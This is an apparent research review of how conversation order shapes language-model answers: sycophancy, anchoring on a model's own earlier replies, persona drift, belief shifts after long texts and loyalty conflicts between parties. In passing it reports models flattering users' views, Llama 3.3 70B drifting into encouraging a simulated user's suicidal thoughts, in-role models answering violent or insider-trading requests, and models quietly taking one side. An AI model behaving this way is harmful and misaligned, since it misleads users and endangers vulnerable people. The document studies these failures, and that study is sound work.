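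When Shapira and colleagues repeated the selection using only claims from credible sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same as in the original selection. Repeating the original selection with different examples of sycophancy reproduced 70 to 85 per cent of them. Sycophancy and accepting claims from credible sources therefore rely on some of the same weights, but the overlap is only partial, so it may be possible to reduce one without the other. These findings apply to agreement on facts. The researchers found no consistent evidence that the same mechanism produces excessive praise for a user's work or validation of a user's moral views.

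This account is compatible with an advantage for the last opinion, but doesn't predict it. A language model that weighed each opinion purely as evidence would reach the same answer in either order. Hogarth and Einhorn's model of step-by-step judgement predicts that the later item will have more influence when opposing items arrive one after the other, but these experiments didn't test whether language models follow that rule. The warning about stubbornness also applies to order effects, because corrections tend to come late in a conversation. A crude fix that made a language model discount the last opinion could also make it ignore a correction.

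### Opinions in separate messages

No experiment in this section puts two people's rival opinions in separate messages and swaps their order. Shapira and colleagues ran a version with several turns, but the model answered first and the claim followed as a challenge. Responses to a challenge are a separate matter, covered in the next section. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* found that how far a model yields to a stated opinion barely predicts how far it yields to a bare objection. The recency effect found within single prompts may therefore not carry over to conversations.

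A direct test could use the boiler dispute. The landlord and the tenant would each send one message without seeing the other's, and the model would give both the same fixed acknowledgement. A third message would ask who should pay. The tester would then swap the order of the two accounts and vary whether the user is the landlord, the tenant or neither. Repeating the test with the model free to reply to each message would show whether its reply to the first party changes the result. If the model favoured the last account after fixed acknowledgements but the first after free replies, the first speaker's advantage would come from the model's own replies.

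## The pull of the model's own first answer

Suppose a model reads the landlord's account of the broken boiler and answers that the tenant should pay. The tenant then sends an inspector's report that blames an old valve, and the model repeats its answer. The model may have weighed the report and found it weak, or it may be showing own-answer anchoring, a model's tendency to keep or build on an answer because it gave that answer earlier.

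A model often has good reason to stay consistent with its first answer. It may have based that answer on material it can no longer see, since some services delete reasoning or search results after the model replies. The answer is then the only trace of that work and deserves some weight. Users also build on earlier answers, so renaming the parts of a program in every reply is a nuisance, even if each set of names is equally good.

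The case is different when the context still contains everything the first answer was based on. Suppose the model gives "tenant" a probability of 75 per cent, and random sampling picks "tenant". That word's presence in the transcript adds no information about the boiler. If someone asks again, the probability should still be 75 per cent, and any rise is own-answer anchoring.

### Showing and hiding the first answer

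Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, measured that rise directly. Their main subject was Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, and the experiment had four steps:

1. The model chooses between two possible latitudes for a city, and the researchers record the probability it gives each one.
2. They write a second prompt that repeats the question. It either shows the model's first answer or puts "xx" in its place.
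3. The second prompt also describes an adviser, another language model that is right between 50 and 100 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent is guessing. The adviser agrees, disagrees, or has its answer replaced by "xx". The researchers invented the adviser, so they could set its answer and accuracy freely.
4. The model gives its final answer.

A language model retains nothing of a conversation beyond its context, so an experimenter can remove its first answer completely by hiding it, which is impossible with a person.

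| Advice | Changed answer, first answer hidden | Changed answer, first answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 12% | 0% |
| Agrees | near 0% | 0% |
| Disagrees | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

The figure of about 12 per cent can be calculated from the others in its column. It is a baseline for how much the model's answers vary between repeat runs, because the model received no new information and couldn't see its earlier answer. When it could see that answer, this random variation disappeared and its confidence in the answer rose by about 21 percentage points, although nothing in the prompt justified the rise.

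Kumaran and colleagues tested three explanations, one of which was that the model copied its first answer without reading the question again. To check this, they used a task that the model always got right, picking the even number from a pair, and replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma abandoned the wrong answer in 74.5 per cent of cases, compared with 8.8 per cent for its real answers, so it wasn't just copying. But it still kept a plainly wrong answer about a quarter of the time.

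Another possibility was that text in the context outweighs knowledge from training. The researchers invented cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that both the facts and the first answer were in the context. The effect was about as large as before.

Finally, they left the first answer visible but told Gemma that a different language model had given it. The effect vanished, with Gemma departing from the answer in 33.2 per cent of cases when it was visible and 31.3 per cent when it was hidden. This suggests that the effect occurs only when the answer is the model's own, or at least when the model treats it as its own. However, the new prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown. The original prompt attached no such warning to Gemma's own answer, so the warning may account for part of the difference.

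Three other models showed the same pull. o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, changed 42.6 per cent of its answers when the first answer was hidden and 18.1 per cent when it was shown. The gap was 16.7 percentage points for the larger Gemma 3 27B and 15.3 for GPT-4o. The first answer always came before the advice, so these results demonstrate anchoring but not a primacy effect.

### How a model can be both stubborn and easily swayed

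In the same experiment, models overreacted to disagreement. With two options, a rational judge should switch answers only if the adviser is more likely to be right than the judge. A judge who is 65 per cent confident should switch if the adviser is right 70 per cent of the time, but not if the adviser is right 60 per cent of the time.

With its first answer hidden, Gemma yielded much too readily. When the adviser was only guessing, Gemma switched more often than not if its confidence was below 77 per cent. That threshold rose to 92 per cent for advisers who were 60 per cent accurate and 96 per cent for those who were 70 per cent accurate. On average, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule implies, and agreeing advice moved it about 1.1 times as far.

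For a rough calculation using the average figures, suppose Gemma is 80 per cent sure of its answer and an adviser with 70 per cent accuracy disagrees. The odds that Gemma is right should fall from 4 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1 (4 × 0.3 ÷ 0.7), so its confidence should fall to about 63 per cent.

- With the first answer hidden, confidence falls by 2.58 times the correct 17 points, to about 37 per cent, and the model switches.
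- With the first answer shown, confidence gains 21 points from own-answer anchoring. It then loses twice the correct 17 points, the ratio Kumaran and colleagues calculated for this condition, and ends at about 67 per cent. The model keeps its answer.

The second result is close to the correct 63 per cent, but only because two large errors nearly cancel, which doesn't happen in every model. GPT-4o almost never changed a visible answer when it received no advice. But when the adviser disagreed, seeing its own answer made little difference, and it changed 83.8 per cent of visible answers and 87.9 per cent of hidden ones.

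Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human approval may have made the models too deferential, but they doubt that sycophancy is the whole explanation, because agreement had so little extra influence. Whatever the cause, a user who says "another expert disagrees" may get a different result from one who supplies a new fact and leaves the model to notice the conflict. If an explicit challenge offsets the anchoring, a new fact alone could have too little effect. Conversations where the facts arrive gradually are a good place to look for this.

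### Answering before the facts are in

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) splits complete instructions into pieces. In one problem, a boy named Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but two melt every 15 minutes. The complete version asks how long he will need. In the split version, a simulated user opens with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and reveals at most one further fact in each message.

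A model that answers as soon as it reads that 20 snowballs are made an hour and the target is 60 will say three hours. The problem later states that eight snowballs melt every hour, so the right answer is five hours. The model has to discard its first calculation instead of adjusting it.

The experiment covered 15 models, six kinds of task and more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Splitting the instructions across messages lowered performance by an average of 39 per cent compared with giving them all at once. When the same pieces were listed in one message, the models kept 95 per cent of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting the instructions across just two messages was enough to lower performance.

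For the coding and mathematics tasks, Laban and Hayashi sorted the conversations by when the model first attempted a full answer:

| First attempt, as a share of the conversation | Average score |
|---|---|
| First 20% | 30.9 |
| 20–40% | 40.5 |
| 40–60% | 51.7 |
| 60–80% | 60.4 |
| Last 20% | 64.4 |

All 15 models scored higher when their first attempt fell in the last group than when it fell in the first. The table is consistent with premature answers doing damage but doesn't prove that they do, because the experimenters did not control when the models answered. A model may wait on problems it understands and guess early on those it doesn't. The simulated conversation also stopped as soon as the model got the answer right. If timing was measured relative to the messages actually exchanged, a correct first attempt always counts as late, which would by itself produce part of the pattern.

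Better evidence comes from a version in which the user repeated every fact in one last message. GPT-4o then had all the information in one place, as it did with the list, and the only difference was the earlier conversation above it. It scored 76.6, compared with 90.9 for the list alone and 59.1 for the ordinary split conversation. The earlier conversation therefore lowered the score by about 14 points, even though the model no longer needed it. That conversation also included the user's messages, so the model's replies may not account for all of the loss.

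The answers also suggest that models build on old attempts. Successive attempts grew longer in three of four tasks, and correct programs from split conversations were 27 per cent longer than those from single messages. The gap between a good run and a bad run of the same instruction also more than doubled in split conversations, to about 50 points. If each reply builds on the last, a chance difference in the first guess can grow into a different final answer.

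One task varied which documents the models received early. The user supplied new documents with each message, and the models rewrote their summaries each time. By the eighth summary, the models cited documents from the first and last messages more than those from the middle. They may have kept citing the first documents because their own earlier summaries already included them, though the experiment did not test this.

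### Whether newer models recover

The loss persists in some newer models, but its size depends heavily on the task. Suresh, Sonale and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Conversation*, gave 18 models two to seven clues to answer questions about short videos, such as which object the user was thinking of. The models could see 24 frames of the video throughout. They kept 97 per cent of their single-paragraph accuracy when the clues came in a list, but only 75 per cent when each clue came in a separate message.

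Every model was less accurate when the clues came one at a time than when they came in a single paragraph. GPT-5.4 kept 82 per cent of its single-paragraph accuracy, xAI's Grok-4.3 kept 92 per cent, and OpenAI's o3 kept 94 per cent. In the earlier experiment with split instructions, o3 had kept only 64 per cent. Both o3 and Grok-4.3 could write much more before answering than the other models could, which may have helped them reconsider. But o3 also reasoned before answering in the earlier experiment, so reasoning alone doesn't prevent the loss of accuracy.

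Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a more encouraging result in medical diagnosis. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, they split 1,035 cases into pieces and told each model to wait until it had enough information before answering. In one version, the model saw the question and the possible diagnoses before any of the evidence, and could answer and revise at any point. In the other, it saw the question only at the end. The final answers in both versions draw on the same evidence, so a gap between them shows how much worse the model does when it has the question, and the chance to commit to an answer, from the start.

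These are the results on the largest set of cases, for the models that nearly always gave a final answer:

| Model | Question first: first answer | Question first: final answer | Question last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.5% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| o4-mini | 76.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 61.4% | 88.8% | 86.0% |
| Med42-v2-70B | 38.5% | 68.3% | 79.0% |
| Med42-v2-8B | 38.7% | 48.9% | 62.5% |
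| OLMo-2-7B | 31.1% | 29.4% | 39.0% |

A premature first answer does not always anchor the final one. GPT-5-mini answered too early but recovered almost completely, changing a wrong first answer to a right final one in 20 per cent of cases and a right one to a wrong one in 1.7 per cent. The two Med42 models, which specialise in medicine, and OLMo-2-7B finished about 10 to 14 points lower than when the question came last.

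Claude Sonnet 4.6 also did well, with 93.2 per cent of its final answers correct, but it gave none in 21.7 per cent of cases. If those cases count as failures, it was right in about 73 per cent of all cases. When the question came last, it answered in all but 2 per cent of cases and was right in 91.2 per cent of them. Its main difficulty seems to have been that it waited too long.

The order of the evidence also affected when a model first gave an answer. Fang and colleagues moved laboratory results to the second, fifth or tenth turn of a ten-turn case. GPT-5-mini gave its first answer immediately after the results in 75 per cent of cases when they came at the second turn, 13.9 per cent at the fifth and 8.3 per cent at the tenth. Striking evidence can prompt an early answer, and whether that matters depends on how well the model later revises it.

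Revision may be easier when the model chooses a diagnosis from a list, because it only has to replace one option with another. A programmer's assistant may have to rebuild a program whose design rests on a wrong guess. The medical prompts also included a warning to wait, unlike those in the split-instruction experiment.

### Taking the earlier replies away

If a model's earlier replies cause the loss in accuracy, deleting them should reduce it. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) deleted these replies in the split mathematics problems and recovered part of the lost accuracy (*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*). Some of the failures they inspected began with a detail that the model had invented in an early reply and then treated as given.

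They also studied real conversations between people and chatbots. Four models, including GPT-5.2, wrote the next reply from either the full history or a version with every user message but a placeholder for each earlier chatbot reply. GPT-5 compared the new replies. Removing the earlier ones lowered quality modestly and made little difference to whether the new reply stayed on topic. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often gave better results than keeping the full text.

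Some earlier replies were worth keeping. In one conversation, a user asked for references and then wrote, "The second one is not working," which nobody could act on without seeing the list. In other conversations, the earlier reply led to errors. One user requested code for a method of grouping data and later asked for a different method, and the model carried over a setting that belonged only to the first. About 36 per cent of users' follow-up messages made sense entirely on their own, so deleting the earlier replies could do little harm in those cases.

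Huang and colleagues used another model to check 729 responses by GPT-5.2 and found harmful carry-over from earlier replies in 104 of them, or 14.3 per cent. The most common type was following the plan of an earlier reply instead of the user's latest request. When they replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, all 96 cases of the three most common types disappeared.

That result was almost certain, because a model can't carry over a false fact from a reply that is no longer there. Some of the 96 errors might also have disappeared if the researchers had rerun the original conversation. Still, the test makes it unlikely that length alone caused the errors.

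Suresh and colleagues have stronger evidence, because they edited the replies in several ways and scored the final answers against known facts. The table shows accuracy for six of their models when clues arrived one at a time:

| Model | Replies kept | Replies deleted | Wrong answer planted | Right answer planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.6% | 50.8% | 15.7% | 92.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 35.1% | 45.1% | 17.6% | 78.8% |
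| InternVL3.5-14B | 40.4% | 52.5% | 23.2% | 70.7% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 22.4% | 24.8% | 5.9% | 90.5% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 20.8% | 27.1% | 8.9% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.2% | 53.8% | 46.0% | 59.1% |

Deleting the replies helped every model, by 2.4 to 12.1 percentage points. The planted answers show how much an earlier reply can control the final one. Changing the planted answer from wrong to right raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy by 77 points, but GPT-4.1's by only 13. Keeping a correct earlier reply can therefore be very useful, though the planted right answers exaggerate that benefit because they reveal the solution. A service that deletes replies also usually can't identify in advance which ones are right.

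In a smaller test, the user chose each new clue to rule out the model's current wrong guess, but three models still held on to their guesses. They were 10 to 23 points less accurate than when they got the clues in a single message, and deleting their replies recovered 7 to 15 of those points.

Suresh and colleagues also found that models' own earlier replies made them depend less on the video. The researchers greyed out the frames that showed the relevant events and, for comparison, the same number of other frames. When the clues came in a single message, greying out the relevant frames lowered seven models' scores by an average of 15.0 points more than greying out the others. When the clues came one at a time, the difference was only 5.7 points, but deleting the models' replies brought it back up to 13.7. The models seem to have relied partly on what they had already written about the video,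 even though they could still look at it.

Much of the text presented as the model's own in these experiments was written by others. Huang and colleagues took their chat histories from logs of other chatbots, and the planted answers came from the experimenters. A model has no record of what it wrote apart from the transcript, so it has to rely on the transcript's labels to tell which messages are its own. GPT-5.2 once apologised for having written "unrelated garbage text" when its replies had been replaced with the unrelated filler. This reliance on labels fits Kumaran's finding that the pull disappeared when the prompt credited the answer to someone else.

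None of these deletions separates the effect of the first reply from that of the later ones. A model that guesses wrongly at the start often repeats the guess in every turn, so its later errors may come from the most recent copy rather than the first. An experimenter could test this by deleting only the first reply in some conversations and only the latest in others.

### Early commitment within a single piece of reasoning

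A reasoning model can also anchor on its own words before the user sees any answer, because each sentence of its reasoning becomes part of the context for the next. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that in models from the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families, the first step has a disproportionate influence on the final answer, and that an error there makes the rest of the reasoning worse.

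Duszenko's experiment on sycophancy, described in the previous section, suggests a slower process. In a chain of 60 sentences, a model would typically commit to the user's mistake between the third and ninth sentences. The two findings are compatible if a first "step" is several sentences long, but they differ on whether the opening words determine the answer. Duszenko studied small models under pressure from a user, so the timing may be different for an ordinary mathematics problem.

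Both findings raise the question of whether a wrong first step causes a wrong answer or is just a sign of a hard problem. Suppose a model attempts 100 easy problems and 100 hard ones, and gets the first step wrong on 10 of the easy ones and 60 of the hard ones. It solves 90 per cent of the easy problems and 30 per cent of the hard ones, whether or not its first step was right.

| First step | Problems | Solved | Success rate |
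|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 90 easy, 40 hard | 81 + 12 = 93 | 72% |
| Wrong | 10 easy, 60 hard | 9 + 18 = 27 | 39% |

Success is 33 points lower after a wrong first step, although the wrong step causes none of the drop. Comparing good and bad openings across different problems can't rule out such a correlation without causation.

An experimenter can rule out the difficulty of the question as an explanation by keeping the problem fixed and changing the opening. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* includes a test that gives models deliberately flawed first steps and measures whether they can recover. Duszenko's before-and-after comparisons of single sentences also keep the problem fixed, so its difficulty can't explain a drop in correct answers. The video experiment applies the same approach to whole conversations by planting replies.

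A wrong start can therefore cause a wrong answer. It is harder to say how often this happens in ordinary use, because planted errors may be cruder than a model's natural ones, and Duszenko selected the sentences with the largest effects. GPT-5-mini's results in the medical cases show that a capable model can often recover from a bad start when it keeps receiving new evidence. Within a single piece of reasoning, a model receives no new evidence and has to find the error itself.

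An early mistake in a calculation can do more harm than a later one without any primacy effect, because more steps depend on it. To test for primacy, an experimenter would plant the same false statement at different points in the reasoning, with the same number of later steps depending on it each time. If the statement did more harm near the beginning, its position would be part of the cause.

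## Whether early roles and loyalties persist

A model that tends to keep its first answer might also keep its first role. Suppose a letting agency sets up a model as the tenant's adviser in the boiler dispute and reassigns it to the landlord ten messages later. If the model goes on arguing the tenant's case, its first role has persisted despite the new instruction.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, define a persona as a consistent set of tendencies across a model's responses, such as agreeing with the user or showing empathy. They distinguish it from the prompt used to elicit it, since the prompt can stay in the context after the behaviour has faded. Persona lock-in occurs when a model keeps an early role or stance after later context should have ended it. Persona drift occurs when a model gradually loses an assigned or default role during a conversation.

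Loyalty here refers to whose interests or instructions a model's behaviour serves, not to any feelings. *Loyal Agents* (2026) also defines it by behaviour. A loyal agent completes the task of its principal, the party it acts for, without giving away information that the other side could exploit, so an agent that refuses to do anything is not loyal.

If lock-in is real, an early role should last longer than the same role introduced later and persist after a legitimate change of instructions. A model that keeps following a role nobody has ended is not showing lock-in, and early context often should keep influencing its answers. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Beyond the Final Prompt*, had GPT-5.4-mini answer the last message of 180 conversations with and without the earlier messages. Removing them changed 44.7 per cent of the answers enough to affect what the user would do. The answer with the full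 history was better in 36.2 per cent of cases and worse in 6.0 per cent.

### Assigned roles tend to fade

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested how well roles last in conversations of more than 100 rounds. They used seven models, from the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to Gemini 2.5 Flash. A system message gave each model one of eight fictional characters, such as the computer HAL 9000 or the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt, and a control version had no character. The user interviewed the character in some conversations and made ordinary requests in others, such as asking for a shortbread recipe. The researchers cut each conversation at ten evenly spaced points and asked the same test questions at each point.

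The models gradually lost their characters' knowledge, style and consistency. Their personality test scores moved away from the character's and towards those of the same model with no character. By the last round, the number of word patterns that distinguished in-character answers from default ones had fallen by 41 per cent. Larger models lost less, but even the largest lost a significant amount. The system message stayed in context throughout, because the longest conversation used about 110,000 tokens of a 262,000-token context window.

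Drift from an assigned role can make a model safer. When asked at the start of an interview how to kill someone painfully, Gemma 3 27B answered in Lestat's voice. After 102 rounds of the interview, it refused to answer.

The characters faded faster when the user made ordinary requests than when the user asked about the character, even after the researchers controlled for length. Questions about the character fill the recent context with the character's talk, which may help the model stay in role. *ANIMASK* (2026) fits this explanation. In its simulated stories, models with an explicit persona kept their character's knowledge, relationships and traits to the end, with average scores between 87 and 96 out of 100 and typically no decline. Without the persona, the model at first worked out the character from the story so far, but then drifted away from that character.

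### The Assistant Axis

Models can also drift away from their default role, that of a helpful assistant. This role comes mainly from training, so it can persist without any early instruction. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a way to measure how close a model is to it, using the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They applied the method to Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B:

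1. They gave each model 275 roles, including "consultant" and "ghost", with five prompts for each role and 240 questions for each prompt.
2. They kept the responses in which the model took on the role and averaged the activations for each role.
3. They averaged the activations for the same questions when the model answered as itself.
4. They subtracted the average of the fully acted roles from the default average. The result is a direction in the space of activations, which they call the Assistant Axis.

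The further a response lies along this direction, the closer the model is to its default role. Pushing the activations the opposite way made the models more willing to claim another identity, so the direction affects behaviour as well as describing it.

To study drift, Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four topics. The tested models stayed close to their default role when helping with code or writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. In a separate case study, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

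The content of the user's latest message explained between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous response. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message, not on where it was before. Their data can't fully separate these two influences, because someone who writes one therapy-like message has usually written several already, so the latest message also carries information about the earlier ones.

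In a smaller example, the subject changes within one conversation. The first user message told Qwen to act as a broker of inside information for illegal share trading, and Qwen complied with several unethical requests. The user then asked ordinary questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and Qwen moved back towards its default role. When the user next asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs.

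### What fading roles say about lock-in

These results count against the idea that a model simply keeps the first role it is given. Luz de Araujo and colleagues put the role at the very beginning and nobody withdrew it, but it still faded. Lu and colleagues found that an early role faded under ordinary questions, and that the model moved away from its default role when the subject changed. If early roles were especially persistent, they should have been most likely to last under these conditions.

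A weaker form of lock-in is still possible. A role given in the first message might fade over 100 rounds but last longer than the same role given in the fiftieth message. Neither study tested giving the role later, so neither can rule this out.

There is little evidence about what happens when someone deliberately withdraws a role. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes an agent that lost the system-level instruction to be "Paul", although its conversation still contained the character. After an ordinary greeting, the agent treated Paul as someone else and denied that it could talk to the user on Discord, a chat service. When the user contradicted it, the agent apparently went back to speaking as Paul. In the first reply, the role disappeared with its instruction, which is the opposite of lock-in. The role's return suggests that the remaining conversation could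 restore it, but the user's contradiction also contributed.

How a conversation ends can also depend more on the model than on the opening. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had two copies of the same model discuss controversial topics for 20 turns. Conversations with the same opening began alike, then separated into regions typical of each model, whether or not the copies had the roles of supporter and opponent. However, they first subtracted the average response on each topic, which removes any lasting influence the opening's topic had on all the models.

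### Beliefs after long conversations and long texts

A model can change its stance even when it has no assigned character. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their position, gave them something to discuss or read, and then asked again.

In the talking conditions, over ten rounds, another model argued with the model or tried to persuade it about moral dilemmas and whether to answer unsafe requests. In the reading conditions, the model read political texts of up to 80,000 words or did research on the web, then answered survey questions on subjects such as gun control.

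The researchers also tested whether models' actions changed along with their stated beliefs. They asked models what they would do, or gave them a task to complete with made-up software tools, so that each choice implied a position. For example, choosing a vegan restaurant implies support for veganism. The table shows how often each model's position changed.

| Condition | GPT-5: stated | GPT-5: actions | Claude 4 Sonnet: stated | Claude 4 Sonnet: actions | Grok 4: stated | Grok 4: actions |
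|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 54.7% | 40.6% | 24.9% | 40.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Persuasion with facts | 72.7% | 43.3% | 27.2% | 37.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Reading | 13.5% | 10.1% | 18.4% | 17.8% | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Web research | 1.7% | 9.9% | 10.6% | 14.9% | 10.8% | 24.7% |

GPT-5's stated position changed in more than half the debates. After reading a text, Grok 4 changed its stated position on more than a quarter of the political questions, moving toward the text's politics.

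The changes in action after reading are harder to interpret. GPT-5's actions changed about as often after research as after reading, although its stated beliefs changed eight times as often after reading. Grok 4's actions changed slightly more often after research. Some of these changes may be chance variation between runs, and repeating the action test with no text in between would show how many.

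A shift in a model's views after it reads a long text doesn't show that the earliest part caused the shift. Suppose a text has four chapters that all support the same policy, and three models each move by 1 nat in the policy's favour. The first model shifts equally in response to each chapter. The second shifts by 0.7 nats in response to the first chapter and the third by 0.7 nats in response to the last, with 0.1 nats from each of the other chapters in both cases. Testing the models only before and after they read the text gives the same result for all three.

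The models give different results only if the chapters disagree. If the first two chapters support the policy and the last two oppose it equally strongly, the evenly weighted model stays at 0. The model that gives the most weight to the first chapter moves by 0.7 + 0.1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.6 in favour, and the one that gives the most weight to the last chapter moves by 0.6 against. Reversing the order of the chapters reverses both results. Geng and colleagues did not vary the order of the text in this way.

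Other results from the same study suggest that later passages also contributed to the shift when the texts were conservative, since it generally kept growing as the amount of text rose from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens. With progressive texts, a shift usually appeared early or not at all. The early passages may have mattered most, or the model may have already shifted as far as it was going to.

Geng and colleagues also hid the sentences most relevant to each question. On a selected set of questions, Grok 4 changed its position 90 per cent of the time after reading conservative texts, whether or not 200 sentences were hidden. They suggest that the overall framing of a text matters more than its specific information. If so, the change may not come from any single passage, early or late.

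### Stored memories as early context

Many chatbots save facts about a user and insert them at the start of later conversations. Suppose a chatbot has stored a user's opinion that landlords are dishonest. Weeks later, the user asks a neutral question about who pays for boiler repairs, and the answer leans against landlords. The user didn't repeat the opinion, but the chatbot had inserted it before the question.

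*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models with 4 to 16 memories in the system prompt. In 200 cases, a stored belief or personal trait could make the model agree with the user on a question that needed an objective answer. In another 200, a memory from one part of the user's life could intrude on an unrelated question. The median failure rate was 97.8 per cent for unwarranted agreement and 53 per cent for intrusion. GPT-5.2 did best, at 59 per cent for agreement and 4 per cent for intrusion.

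These rates exaggerate how often the problem occurs in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for cases that made models fail and counted a case as a failure if any of three responses failed. A model that failed 53 per cent of cases could have failed in as few as 18 per cent of its responses, if each failed case had only one failed response.

The memories caused much of the problem. Swapping them between cases cut intrusion by a factor of 2 to 12, depending on the model, and turning them off substantially reduced unwarranted agreement. Their influence also lasted into longer conversations. When Pulipaka and colleagues put 150 of the questions at the end of multi-turn conversations, the failure rates stayed close to the original ones, even when the earlier turns were about something else.

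A stored belief can therefore influence answers long after the user expressed it. But this isn't evidence of primacy, because the memories were always in the system prompt. They may have influenced answers because they came first, because system prompts carry authority, or simply because they were in the context. Moving the same memories to a later user message would help separate these explanations.

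### Conflicting instructions in different orders

The best evidence on whether a model keeps following an early instruction comes from Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*. They wrote 1,080 software tasks with conflicting instructions, such as two different ways to format the names in a file. They kept each instruction's wording fixed and varied its position, the type of message it appeared in and the label naming its source. They tested 14 models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families, most of them with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 26 set-ups.

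In one experiment, an instruction from the user conflicted with a saved note from an earlier session, and each came first in half the trials. When both were in the same message, the models followed the first in 72 to 95 per cent of the replies that followed one of the two. When they were in separate messages, the share fell to 23 to 63 per cent, and the models followed the later one more often in 16 of the 26 set-ups. Splitting the same two instructions across messages could therefore change primacy into recency.

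Under OpenAI's published rules, a later instruction replaces an earlier one of equal authority, so a preference for the later message may be justified. The preference for the first line within a message is harder to justify.

Models did not generally keep following an operator's policy at the start of the context when later instructions conflicted with it. The Qwen 3 models followed the policy in only 6 to 17 per cent of these conflicts, and the Qwen 3.5 models in 12 to 42 per cent. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to rank system and developer messages above user messages, followed it in 63 and 76 per cent of the conflicts where they acted on either instruction. The policy came first in all three families, so its position alone can't explain why the gpt-oss models followed it more often.

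*ConInstruct* (2025) reports the opposite order effect within a single instruction. It added a constraint that conflicted with an existing one, and models were more likely to follow the new constraint when it came after the old one than when it came before. The results may differ because Laddha and colleagues used short, bare instructions, while those in *ConInstruct* included several other requirements. It isn't safe to assume that a model will follow the first of two conflicting instructions in a message.

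### Which party a model serves

A model that follows the first formatting instruction it receives won't necessarily serve the first party it is told to represent. *Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing loyalty by giving five models two opposing roles at once. For example, a single system prompt might tell the model to act as both a buyer who wants the lowest price and a seller who wants the highest. Neither role had priority, and the researchers tried both orders. They used eight pairs of roles with 20 tasks per pair, 10 favouring each role.

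The order of the roles mattered little compared with what the roles were and how the prompt combined them. The models took one side in 45 per cent of responses, and in the market tasks they sided with the buyer 34 percentage points more often than with the seller. Half the responses didn't mention any conflict, although the models pointed one out 96 per cent of the time when asked whether the roles were compatible. A user could therefore get one-sided help without knowing it.

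Both roles were introduced together, so the models never served one party before meeting the other. Other research covers longer dealings between parties but doesn't settle whether order matters. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tests 13 models that act for one person, the principal, while another person puts pressure on them. The concern is that models learn to help whoever is speaking, which would favour the latest speaker over the principal. A model that resists the pressure is doing what it was assigned to do, so its loyalty is not evidence of lock-in. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants that deal with people other than their user, lists the trade-offs of loyalty to a principal among the unresolved problems.

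Experiments that vary which party a model serves first seem to be rare. A direct test could again use the boiler dispute. The landlord and the tenant would each tell the model, in confidence, the largest share of the repair bill they would pay. The model would then propose how to split the bill. The experimenter would keep both messages the same and combine three variables:

- Order: the landlord's message or the tenant's comes first.
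- Role: the model represents the landlord, the tenant or neither.
- Authority: the two have equal authority, the landlord has more, or the tenant has more.

This gives 18 versions. The proposed split measures whom the model favours, and any leak of a confidential figure is a further sign. The main possible influences predict different results:

| Main influence | Who should pay less |
|---|---|
| Primacy | Whoever wrote first, whatever the roles and authority |
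| Recency | Whoever wrote last, whatever the roles and authority |
| Assigned role | The party the model represents, in both orders |
| Authority | The party with more authority, in both orders |
| Preference for a party | Always the landlord, or always the tenant |

To test lock-in, the agency running the service would then reassign the model from one party to the other and ask for a new proposal. A second copy would see the same messages from the two parties but represent the new party from the start. If the reassigned model still favoured its old party more than the second copy did, the early role would have persisted despite a legitimate change. Repeating the test with the model's earlier replies replaced by fixed ones would show how much of the effect came from own-answer anchoring.

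Another version would assign the model the same role in either the first message or the eleventh, follow it with the same ordinary requests, and count how many the model answers before the role fades. If lock-in occurs, the role assigned in the first message should last longer.

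## First speakers and first offers among AI agents

Suppose a letting agency sets up three AI agents, each a language model, to settle the boiler dispute by discussion. The first agent blames the tenant, and the other two read its message before writing anything. If the second agent agrees, the third reads two messages against the tenant, even though the second may only have been following the first.

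A first speaker's small influence can grow as more agents respond. Suppose the evidence is evenly balanced, so each agent working alone would blame the tenant half the time, and each earlier message blaming the tenant multiplies an agent's odds of doing the same by 1.5. If the first agent blames the tenant, the second does so 60 per cent of the time. If both do, the third agrees 69 per cent of the time, and after three such messages the fourth agrees 77 per cent of the time. The group appears increasingly certain, even though the first agent was equally likely not to blame the tenant.

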